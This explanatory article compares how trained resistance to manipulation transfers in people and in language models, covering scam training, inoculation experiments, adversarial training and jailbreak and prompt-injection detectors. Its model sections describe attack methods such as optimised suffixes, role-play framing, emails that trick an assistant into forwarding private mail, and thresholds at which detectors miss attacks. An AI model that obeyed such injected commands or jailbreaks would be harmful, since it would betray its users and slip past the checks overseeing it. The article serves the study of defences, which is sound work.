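# Near and far transfer of trained resistance to manipulation in people and language models

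## What near and far transfer of resistance mean

Resistance to manipulation is the ability to notice an attempt at deceptive or otherwise illegitimate influence and not give in to it. Training can strengthen it in people. Employers send their staff simulated scam emails, and psychologists have developed warnings, games and inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened, already refuted example of manipulation. Developers similarly train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on attacks paired with the correct response. But attackers rarely limit themselves to the examples used in training. Whether resistance carries over to other attacks is a question of transfer, the psychologists' term for the effect of learning in one context on performance in another.

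Suppose an accounts clerk takes a course on fake invoices and learns to check the sender's address, distrust a sudden change of bank details, and phone the supplier on a number already on file. Months later, a stranger on a dating site starts writing to the clerk every evening and, after weeks of affection, asks for money to pay a hospital bill. The clerk has no invoice to check and no supplier to phone, but this fraud, like those in the course, relies on a false identity and a made-up reason to pay.

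A developer might train a language model to refuse requests for poison recipes even when an attacker appends an optimised string of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model processes text. A program finds the string by trying changes and keeping those that make the model more likely to comply, so the result often looks like gibberish. After training, a user might propose, in fluent and friendly prose, to rehearse a play with the model. The model would play a retired chemist who explains the craft to an apprentice, and the apprentice's first question would be about poison.

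### Near transfer, far transfer and the distances between

Transfer is near when training improves performance on cases that closely resemble the trained ones, and far when the new cases share only an underlying principle with them. For the clerk, a fake invoice from an unfamiliar supplier would test near transfer, and the romance scam tests far transfer. For the model, a newly optimised string would test near transfer, and the role-play tests far transfer.

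The distinction comes from research on education. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, illustrate near transfer with a garage mechanic who repairs a new model of car built much like earlier ones, and far transfer with a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or investment. They warn that both terms are intuitive and rest on no strict measure of closeness. One of their examples is hard to classify. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves rings of different sizes between pegs under fixed rules. Another puzzle has almost the same structure but a completely different story, in which three monsters pass crystal globes to one another. Many scams are similar to each other in this way. For example, an email in the chief executive's name and a phone call from a supposed fraud department can both work by invoking someone else's authority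 and rushing the target.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, replaced the single distance with nine dimensions. Three concern content, meaning what the learner transfers:

- the learned skill, which may be anything from a fixed procedure to a broad principle;
- the performance change, meaning the kind of improvement a tester looks for, such as speed, accuracy or a better approach;
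- the memory demands, which are low if the learner only has to carry out the skill and high if the learner must first recall it and see that it fits.

The other six concern context, meaning when and where the learner transfers what they learned. They are knowledge domain (subject matter), physical context (place), temporal context (delay), functional context (purpose, such as coursework or everyday life), social context (alone or with others) and modality (form, such as reading or conversation).

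A single case can be near on one dimension and far on another. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in class and, over the winter break, discusses with a relative whether the relative's child will have brown eyes. The subject matter and date are close to those of the original lesson, but the place and modality are quite different. The two opening cases can be analyzed the same way.

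| Dimension | Fake invoices, then a romance scam | Optimised strings, then a role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Far: from suppliers and payments to courtship | Near: both attacks ask for the same poison recipe |
| Temporal context | Far: months pass and the clerk may forget | Hardly applies: the trained model stays as it is until someone retrains it |
| Functional context | Far: from a duty at work to private life | Fairly far: from a plain request to a piece of fiction |
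| Modality | Near while the stranger writes, farther once the stranger phones | Near: text both times, though gibberish in one case and prose in the other |
| Memory demands | Far: the course announced that fakes were coming, the dating site does not | Near: no announcement in either case |

The clerk has to transfer the training a long way on nearly every row of the taxonomy, and the model on hardly any. The biggest change for the model is the method of attack, which has no row of its own in a taxonomy made for human learners. So if the clerk pays, the reason may be forgetting, loneliness or the unfamiliar setting, and the clerk may still understand fraud well in the abstract. If the model complies, fewer such explanations are available, and the change of method is the most likely one.

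Problems like this led Barnett and Ceci to reject a single effect size for far transfer. An effect size is a standardised measure of how much a treatment changes an outcome. One study might test people on the same kind of phishing email a year after training and find an effect of 0.5, while another tests them on a different kind of scam the same afternoon and finds 0.1. Both tests could be called far, the first in time and the second in subject matter. The average, 0.3, describes neither transfer over time nor transfer to a new kind of scam. Barnett and Ceci say such comparisons set "apples and oranges" side by side, and they blame this for a century of argument about whether far transfer happens at all. They propose classifying each study by its position on every dimension and asking under which conditions transfer occurs.

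Researchers still have not settled on a common practice. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, point out that "context" means different things in different fields. In memory research it often means the physical surroundings, such as being underwater or on land, whereas in educational training it frequently means how similar the materials are, or how similar the mental operations they require are.

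Learners and researchers may also disagree about how similar two tasks are. Kaminske's *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes two experiments that Menendez published in 2026. Participants watched a short video about metamorphosis in ladybugs, judged which other animals go through it, and sorted pictures of animals by similarity. Their groupings often differed from a biologist's. For example, some put shrimp with aquatic animals in general, or snakes with worms. The closer participants placed an animal to the ladybug, the more likely they were to attribute metamorphosis to it. Something similar could hold for resistance to manipulation. Two scams that a researcher classifies separately may feel alike to the person who receives them, and a model may process two attacks in similar ways even if they look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers who label a test "far" are therefore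 also assuming that the learner will find it different from the training.

Kaminske also describes overextension, a stage beyond far transfer in which people use what they learned in cases where it does not apply. A clerk who treated every affectionate message as fraud would be overextending what the course taught.

### Attacks on language models and the training loop

The attacks that developers train against fall into two broad kinds. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse. Both the optimised string and the role-play about the chemist are jailbreaks. In a prompt injection the user is innocent, and an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works for that user. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report from Google DeepMind on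 its Gemini models, give a typical case. A user regularly asks Gemini to summarise and categorise unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing a command. Gemini fetches the inbox, reads the command along with everything else and, if the attack works, forwards the user's private emails to the attacker. (Shi and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and class jailbreaks as a direct form; keeping "prompt injection" for the indirect form alone makes the two easier to tell apart.)

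Jailbreaks and injected instructions put different demands on a model. In a jailbreak, the request itself is usually objectionable, however it is presented. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task, but it is wrong in the example because the instruction came from someone with no right to give it. Shi and colleagues observe that even a model that never produces harmful content could follow injected instructions, because they would look legitimate to it.

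An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same method. Role-play prompts are one family and optimised strings are another, and either can be used for a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Researchers can define families broadly or narrowly, for example by treating all fiction as one family or by separating plays from interactive games. With scams as with attacks on models, narrower families make it easier to report success on a "new" family that closely resembles an old one.

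Adversarial training is the standard way of teaching a model to withstand such attacks. Shi and colleagues use the term loosely for any method that trains on adversarial data. In its basic form it is a loop:

1. Attack the model as it currently stands and collect the attacks.
2. Add them, with the correct responses, to a pool that also holds the attacks from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model on a mixture of examples from the pool and ordinary, clean examples.
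4. Return to the first step with the updated model.

The procedure in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) follows this pattern for classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories instead of writing replies. Each round adds 200 new attacked examples, optimised against the current model, to the pool. The researchers then train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and a clean training set, and save a copy after every round to compare different amounts of training.

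The attacker starts afresh in each round of the loop because attacks aimed at an earlier version of the model may no longer work on the current one. The pool keeps old attacks in use so that the model is less likely to lose its resistance to them as it learns about new ones. The clean examples penalise a model that treats everything as an attack. A chatbot should refuse a jailbreak, but when it encounters a prompt injection, it should ignore the planted command and carry on with the user's task.

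Training adjusts the model to make fewer errors on the training examples, but nothing in the loop specifies what it should learn from them. If every attack in the pool is an optimised string, the model could avoid most errors either by refusing whenever gibberish follows a request or by understanding that someone is trying to get round the rules.

### Two hypotheses about what the training leaves behind

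One hypothesis is that training teaches specific attack patterns. The clerk learns the warning signs of fake invoices, and the model becomes sensitive to the look of optimised strings. The other hypothesis is that training teaches a general concept of manipulation, which could also help the clerk recognise manipulation by a suitor and the model recognise it from a playwright.

Both ideas have precedents in research on learning. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike concluded that transfer depends on "identical elements" shared by two tasks, and that most tasks share too few for much transfer to occur. Learned patterns are the simplest kind of identical element. Perkins and Salomon keep Thorndike's principle but argue that the shared element can be very abstract: arteries and electrical networks both branch because both must deliver something to a region point by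 point. Manipulation could be a similarly abstract element, shared by the invoice and the love letter. Perkins and Salomon also distinguish two mechanisms of transfer. In "low road" transfer, familiar features trigger a practised response, as when a car driver uses the steering wheel of a rented truck. "High road" transfer takes deliberate effort, because the learner abstracts a principle and searches for places where it applies. These mechanisms only partly match the two hypotheses, since a person or a model might apply a well-practised concept without deliberation.

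To have the concept of manipulation, a learner must respond to illegitimate influence itself, whatever form it takes, and not to the features that usually accompany it. For a person, influence is illegitimate when it works by deception or by pressure that leaves no room for judgement. For a model, it also depends on who is entitled to give instructions, so a sentence that is a proper command from the user becomes an attack when it appears in a stranger's email. Honest requests can share the usual features of manipulation. Suppliers do change banks, partners do fall ill, novelists have good reasons to ask for a sinister chemist character, and a pasted error log can look much like a string optimised to attack a model. A learner with the concept would let these through and still stop their manipulative counterparts.

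A person can also know a concept and fail to use it in time. The review *Transfer* divides the process into three steps: recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it accurately and applying it to the new situation. The clerk could define fraud correctly if asked and still never think of it during weeks of tender correspondence. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training, reports that Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely when the learner goes from a deep general principle to a specific task, the trained and new tasks have similar requirements, and little depends on memory. Teaching the clerk to verify any request for money through a channel the other party did not choose would meet the first condition better than teaching a list of the signs of a false invoice.

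Intermediate outcomes are also possible, and perhaps more likely than either extreme. The clerk might acquire a concept that covers every request for money from someone unverified but doesn't help against political propaganda. A model might learn to disregard any command in retrieved documents, whatever its wording, but remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. Such concepts are far more general than a pattern but don't cover all manipulation.

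*A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, explains that psychologists commonly treat near transfer as a sign that learners have retained the material and far transfer as a sign that they have understood it. That inference is riskier for resistance to manipulation, because people or models with no concept of manipulation can succeed in the same way through general suspicion (rejecting more messages of every kind) or harm recognition (refusing because the content is harmful).

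Whether training teaches specific patterns or a general concept matters because defenders do not know which attacks are coming. Shi and colleagues call it intractable to enumerate all possible attacks on a model, and conclude that training against known ones cannot justify a claim that the model is truly robust. Fraudsters and jailbreakers also look for gaps in their targets' defenses and keep using the ones that work. If training teaches only patterns, each new family of attacks succeeds until someone notices it, collects examples and retrains people or models. A general concept could protect even the first target of a new attack.

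## How tests can separate learned patterns from a general concept

After training, attacks on a person or a language model may succeed less often because the person or model learned patterns, formed a general concept of manipulation, became more suspicious in general, or learned to recognize harm. The drop alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but researchers can do so by choosing test material on which the explanations predict different results.

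### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | Trained families (fresh examples) | New families | Harmless lookalikes | Manipulations whose requested act looks innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned patterns | Fewer attacks succeed | Little or no change | The learner rejects more of those that carry a trained pattern | Little or no change, unless they carry a trained pattern |
| General concept | Fewer attacks succeed | Fewer attacks succeed | The learner accepts them as before | Fewer succeed |
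| General suspicion | Fewer attacks succeed | Fewer attacks succeed | The learner rejects more of them, and more ordinary messages too | Fewer succeed, but so do honest versions of the same request |
| Harm recognition | Fewer succeed if they ask for something harmful | Fewer succeed if they ask for something harmful | The learner accepts them, unless the topic sounds dangerous | No change |

All four explanations predict improvement on the trained families. Improvement on a new family is evidence against narrow patterns but is consistent with the other three explanations, so researchers also need the kinds of material in the last two columns to tell those three apart.

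A harmless lookalike is an honest message that superficially resembles an attack. For example, a colleague's email may begin "Please ignore my previous message", much like a prompt injection, and then announce a new meeting time. *CourtGuard* (2025), which presents a prompt injection detector, uses NotInject, an existing collection of benign prompts that contain words associated with injections. A model that rejects many of these prompts has either learned to reject those words or become suspicious in general. Testing it on ordinary messages helps to show which, because only general suspicion should make it reject more of those too.

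Some manipulators ask for something that is harmless in itself. For example, a caller posing as an auditor might ask a clerk which day the company pays its suppliers. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave a similar prompt to ten guard models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chatbot. In the prompt, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A model that has only learned to refuse poison recipes has no basis for flagging this request, while a model with a concept of manipulation might flag it because the claim is unverified.

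Matched pairs make the comparison stricter. Researchers can put the same sentence, such as "Forward the March invoice to this address", in the user's own message and in an email that the model retrieves. Because the request is identical, neither harm recognition nor suspicion of every message can explain why a model obeys the user and ignores the email. A narrow rule against commands in retrieved emails could still explain it. To rule that out, researchers would need matched pairs from families that the training left out.

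The table describes pure cases, but training will often produce a mixture. A model might thoroughly learn what optimised strings look like and also become slightly more likely to treat any other input as suspicious. Tests then need to measure how much of the improvement each explanation accounts for.

### Held-out families and the transfer matrix

In a held-out family test, researchers leave one attack family out of training and measure how often its attacks succeed before and after training. They usually repeat this for each family. The result estimates how well a model trained on all known attack families would resist an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't show which of the trained families helped.

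Researchers can fill that gap with a full transfer matrix. They train a separate copy of the model on each family alone, then test every copy on every family. The invented figures below show attack success rates for two families.

| Training (illustration) | Success of optimised strings | Success of role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Optimised strings only | 10% | 50% |
| Role-play only | 65% | 20% |

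The cells in which training and test match (10% and 20%) measure near transfer, as long as the test uses new examples. The other two trained cells (50% and 65%) measure transfer between families. In this illustration, training on strings helps against role-play more than training on role-play helps against strings. A held-out test on role-play alone would miss this difference. An extra column showing how often harmless messages were refused would show whether suspicion had grown.

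The method comes from research on image classifiers. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against five types of attack that distort images, then tested each classifier on all five at several strengths. Training against strong elastic attacks, which warp an image as if it were printed on rubber, generally improved accuracy on those attacks and reduced it on all the others. A classifier that had learned a concept covering every attack should not show this pattern, but one that had specialised in a single attack could.

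### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the improvement on a new family divided by the improvement on the trained one. In the illustration, training on strings lowers the success rate of strings from 80% to 10%, a drop of 70 percentage points, and that of role-play from 80% to 50%, a drop of 30 points. The ratio is 30/70, or about 0.43.

Percentage points treat a fall from 10% to 5% like a fall from 80% to 75%, although the attacker loses half of all successes in one case and a sixteenth in the other. Log-odds correct for this. For a success rate p, they are

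L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

which gives 1.39 for 80%, 0 for 50% and −2.20 for 10%. The improvement is 1.39 on role-play and 3.58 on strings, so the ratio becomes 0.39.

Both versions compare role-play with strings and assume that the two families are equally hard to defend against, which may be false. Suppose direct training on role-play would have reduced its success rate to 20%, as in the matrix. This is the family's ceiling, the best result the same kind of training achieves with the right examples. Going from 80% to 20% is an improvement of 2.77 in log-odds. Training on strings achieved 1.39 of that, a ratio of 0.50.

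The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If role-play were so hard that direct training only reached 50%, training on strings would have worked as well as direct training, and the ratio would be 1. If direct training reached 1%, the ratio would be 0.23. The simpler calculation gives 0.39 in every case because it leaves out what direct training on role-play can achieve. Without the direct-training baseline, researchers may conclude that a family is distant from the one used in training when it is actually just hard to learn.

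Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used a similar baseline to score image classifiers. They add up a classifier's accuracy against an attack at six strengths, divide by the total that classifiers reach after training directly on that attack, and multiply by 100. Unlike the transfer ratio, the score does not subtract the starting point, so a classifier with no adversarial training still averages 14 on the six attacks reserved for testing. As they trained on larger distortions of one standard type, from size 4 to size 32, near transfer improved but far transfer worsened. The score on that type rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average on the six reserved attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

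### Telling discrimination from suspicion

A model that refuses everything stops every attack, so any measure based on attacks alone can reward suspicion. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, avoids this by counting false alarms too. Let H be the share of attacks that a person or model flags, and F the share of harmless messages that it flags. For a chatbot, flagging can mean refusing a jailbreak or disregarding an injected command. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives the standard formulas for discrimination (d') and response bias (c):

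d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69% and about −1 for 16%. A higher d' means the person or model is better at telling attacks from harmless messages. A positive c means a bias towards calling messages harmless, and a negative c means a bias towards calling them attacks.

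Suppose, again as an illustration, that detection of a new family rises from 50% to 69% after training.

| Illustration | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| After, if false alarms rise | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| After, if false alarms stay level | 69% | 16% | 1.49 | 0.25 |

If false alarms rise to 31%, the model tells attacks from harmless messages no better than before, and only its general suspicion has grown. If they stay at 16%, discrimination has improved. A study that reported only detection could not distinguish these outcomes. Nor could the direction of change in c, which falls in both cases. Because c measures the threshold for flagging relative to the midpoint between attacks and harmless messages, it falls when the threshold drops, but also when attacks become easier to recognise and the midpoint moves. A lower c alone therefore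 does not establish general suspicion.

Readers of studies on people need to check which category each study treats as the signal. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* treats true information as the signal, so a "false alarm" is a false story that someone believes. Under that convention, growing suspicion raises c instead of lowering it. The distinction matters for results like those in *Re-examining the bad news game*, which reports a reanalysis of experiments with Bad News, a game against misinformation. In all but two cases, the reanalysis found a more cautious response bias but no better discrimination.

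Researchers cannot infer how often people reject genuine messages from how often they fall for deceptive ones. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, had 150 students handle 40 emails, some phishing and some genuine, and found that falling for phishing and throwing away genuine email were distinct tendencies.

The result also depends on which harmless messages a test includes. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried several instructions for using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to judge whether a text contained an attack. With the plainest instruction, the judge caught 11% of prompt injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts, which gives a d' of 0.97. When the instruction cast the model as a security analyst, it caught 93% and flagged 18.9%, for a d' of 2.36. The security analyst also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from a benchmark in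 which attackers hide commands in emails, so it could separate injections from general chat but hardly from ordinary emails in the same format. Against those emails, d' is only about 0.13, though this is approximate because the 93% also covers injections from other collections.

### Confounds in transfer tests

Two families with different names may overlap unintentionally. Fomin trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of openly harmful requests. When Fomin left out one of these two at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in the missing dataset. When both were missing, it caught 44.6%, so much of the apparent transfer had come from the other dataset. Leaving out the jailbreak datasets together rather than one at a time made little difference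 (69.8% instead of 70.8%), but some of the mixed datasets that stayed in training also contained jailbreaks.

Overlap among the harmless messages can also make a test misleading. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly just by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin evaluated the probe by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probe scored 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Removing the features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the result, so those features do not fully explain the gap.

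A nearly perfect test result can be hard to interpret. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluated AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. In each of four rounds, the researchers left one attack family out of training. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But all four families pursue the same goal, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. AdvGuard may have learned to recognise requests for hidden instructions, which would be useful and fairly general but far short of a concept of manipulation. Attack families may also overlap inside the model, as *Jailbreak steering generalization* (2024) found preliminary evidence that different types of jailbreak work through similar internal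 mechanisms.

An attack family that researchers hold out of safety training may still have been in the model's pretraining data, the text from which it first learned language. Well-known jailbreaks circulate widely online, along with explanations of how they work. Comparing the model before and after safety training removes only part of this problem, since the training may teach the model to act on what it had already read. Researchers can address this by writing new attacks. In Young's tests, Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard model on public prompts, classified 91.0% of those prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study.

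That drop has several possible causes besides memorisation, as Young acknowledges. The new prompts used business or research language, so they were a different kind of attack as well as an unseen one. Harmless prompts, which a guard should let through, also made up more than a third of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts. A guard that flags few prompts would therefore do much better on the public set even if it had memorised nothing.

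*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even steeper fall. On a test that overlapped with public data, a detector from the security company ProtectAI achieved a perfect F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. It scored zero on 200 unseen prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation, but these prompts are plain requests that don't use role-play or any other jailbreak technique. A detector designed to spot such techniques would fail on plain requests whether or not it had memorised its training data. Fomin found that a ProtectAI detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests.

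Transfer can also appear where the held-out attack is simply weak. One of the image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* seemed to resist elastic distortions it had never trained on, as long as they were small. Larger ones revealed that its resistance did not transfer. For language models, an attack's strength depends partly on the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The apparent winner had 392 responses per request to choose from, and its rival had one. If an attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

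1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, this is already 98%.

Allowing many attempts can also hide transfer. Suppose training on another family reduces the chance that a single role-play attempt succeeds from 20% to 5%. With 50 attempts per request, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from almost 100% to 92%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna reversed when they changed the limits on the attacks. Under the original settings, repeatedly rewriting the request beat a science-fiction scenario by 32 percentage points. When each method could produce at most five responses, rewriting trailed by 50 points, although this change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting method ran.

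Someone or something must also decide whether an attack succeeded, and the judge's errors may differ between families. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, two models both give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss successes on one model and to invent them on the other.

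Translation attacks, which put a request into a language with little training data such as Zulu, are an extreme case of how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues measured a rate of 96.0% with a judge that only checks whether refusal phrases are absent, and 2.7% with a language model that rates whether the answer is specific and convincing. When they read 50 of Vicuna's responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. In a held-out test on these attacks, the model would look nearly defenceless with the first judge and have almost no room to improve with the second.

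A test cannot measure transfer well when scores have little room to change. If a new family succeeded only 3% of the time before training, its success rate cannot fall by much afterwards, and a small change cannot be used to judge transfer. If two trained models both score near 100%, the test cannot show which learned more. A low starting score can also make a model appear to generalise well, and a guard that guessed at random would show no drop at all. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B started at 56.2% accuracy, so it had little room to fall, and Young calls it the best generaliser of the guard models because it lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts. At rates of 0% and 100%, z and log-odds also become infinite. Researchers commonly add half a case to each count before calculating, which keeps the numbers finite but does not make up for the missing information.

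Fixed test sets can also overstate a model's resistance. Strings optimised against an earlier version of the model may fail on the current one simply because further training has changed it. Researchers can estimate how many strings fail for this reason by testing them on a control model given the same amount of training on harmless text. A better test is to optimise new strings against the trained model, or to use adaptive attacks that respond to its defence. Fomin warns that even a detector that does well on new datasets may fail against an attacker who tries to evade it.

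### Why a detector's overall score can mislead

A detector needs a threshold for flagging prompts, and an overall score such as AUROC does not show how well the detector performs at that threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four models and twelve families of jailbreak. They first set each threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. At that threshold, the detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it lowered MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection rate had therefore depended on a threshold that caused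 more false alarms on real users' prompts than on the curated ones.

The averages also hid large differences between families. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the SAA family, which adds an optimised suffix to a request, yet it caught only 0.2% of these attacks at the new threshold. If the scores had followed the bell curves that d' assumes, the same AUROC would have meant catching roughly 55%. Instead, nearly all the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but just too low to trigger an alarm. A small shift in the threshold can therefore greatly change the detection rate, as it did on Llama-2, where detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. With a stricter false-alarm target of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families.

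Tehabsim and colleagues combined the SAA method with 850 harmful requests to find out whether the problem was the suffix or the request. On Llama-3, MTK detected 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it. This resembles harm recognition, since MTK detected most of the harmful requests until the attack disguised them. The resemblance is imperfect because MTK measures how far a prompt departs from the usual pattern of harmless prompts, not how harmful it is, and because removing the suffix helped very little on Vicuna.

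MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half of them harmless and half malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of SAA. Reporting only an average over all twelve families would obscure the decline on Llama-3, because that average rose from 72% to 75%.

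## Laboratory experiments on people taught to resist persuasion

In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire compared undisputed beliefs to people raised in a germ-free environment, who seem robust but have not had to build up defences. People rarely hear objections to the idea that they should brush their teeth, for example, so they hold it with great confidence but have no practice in defending it. According to McGuire's inoculation theory, a weak attack on such a belief, presented with its refutation, prepares people to resist a strong attack later. If the preparation also works against arguments or techniques it did not cover, researchers call this cross-protection.

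### Refuting the same arguments or different ones

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested 168 psychology students for cross-protection. The students believed they were helping to develop a test of analytical thinking. They read short messages about four claims about health that nearly all students accepted, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year.

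A refutational defence named two arguments against a belief and rebutted them in detail, while a supportive defence gave two arguments for it. An attack developed two arguments against the belief. For the belief about yearly visits to the doctor, McGuire prepared two pairs of counterarguments. The first pair was that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The second was that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment. A student who had read a refutation of one pair could then read an attack that used either the same pair or the other one.

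Afterwards the students rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 when they had read nothing about the belief, and 9.94 when they had read only an attack. The table gives the averages for students who read a defence first.

| Defence before the attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
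| Supporting arguments only | Does not apply | 10.54 |
| Refutation and supporting arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone prevented most of the damage from the arguments it covered and almost none of the damage from new ones. The transfer ratio from refuted to new arguments is 0.02/2.22, or about 0.01. When the students also read supporting arguments, the ratio rises to 1.31/1.57, or about 0.83. Supporting arguments gave little protection by themselves, although students who read them and faced no attack held their beliefs most firmly, at 13.48. People's conviction after a lesson is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist persuasion.

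McGuire explained this by proposing that refutation does two things. It makes particular counterarguments less plausible, and it shows people that their belief is open to attack, which motivates them to look for reasons to hold it. The students faced the attack in the same session and had never needed such reasons before, so the motivation helped little unless the experimenter supplied some. In two earlier experiments with two days or a week between defence and attack, refutation alone gave considerable protection against new arguments. McGuire suspected that the participants had used the time to find their own reasons, and therefore predicted that protection against new arguments would first grow with time and then fade as the motivation wore off.

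This is cross-protection, but it doesn't require a concept of manipulation. Students who have more reasons to see a doctor every year can withstand more objections to that advice, but they are no better prepared for an attack on penicillin. The experiment also counted resistance to any counterargument as success, even if the counterargument was good. One of the four beliefs was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, a practice that health authorities have since abandoned for the general public. A student who held on to this poor advice against every argument would have had a perfect score.

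### Teaching people which appeals deserve trust

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, trained people to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate authorities in advertisements, rather than to defend a belief. An expert who speaks about their own field is a legitimate authority, while a model dressed up as an expert is not. After the training, people found advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive.

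The result looks much more like discrimination between the two kinds of advertisement than general suspicion, which should have made both less persuasive. In a further experiment, the resistance extended to advertisements not used in the training, persisted, and appeared outside the laboratory.

All of these advertisements still relied on authority, so the test was far from the training in time and place but near in the method of persuasion. A person could pass by learning a single rule, "check whether the expert is really an expert", which would not help against flattery or a false deadline. A simple explanation for the rise in trust for legitimate authorities is that the lesson told people which authorities deserve to be believed.

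The researchers found that participants resisted most when the training showed them that they too could be fooled, as well as teaching them the rule. People tend to think that deceptive advertising works on others but not on themselves, and the training dispelled this illusion. The finding resembles McGuire's account of refutation, in which people prepare a defence only after they discover that they need one.

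### The Bad News game and headlines without its techniques

Many newer inoculation programmes teach the techniques of misinformation, so that one lesson can apply to many topics. In Bad News, a free browser game, the player builds a fake news empire by winning followers while staying credible. The game takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling, which means baiting others into an angry reaction.

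*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) reports two experiments that surveyed players inside the game. It gives the results as Cohen's d, which here is the average change in a rating divided by the standard deviation of the changes. This is different from the d' of signal detection theory. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

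In the first experiment, 1,216 players rated the reliability of the same nine social media posts on a scale of 1 to 7 before and after playing the game. Six posts were real examples of the six techniques, one was a false claim about the coronavirus, and two were genuine news. The average rating fell from 2.58 to 2.22 for the seven misleading posts (d = 0.37) and from 5.35 to 5.18 for the genuine news (d = 0.10).

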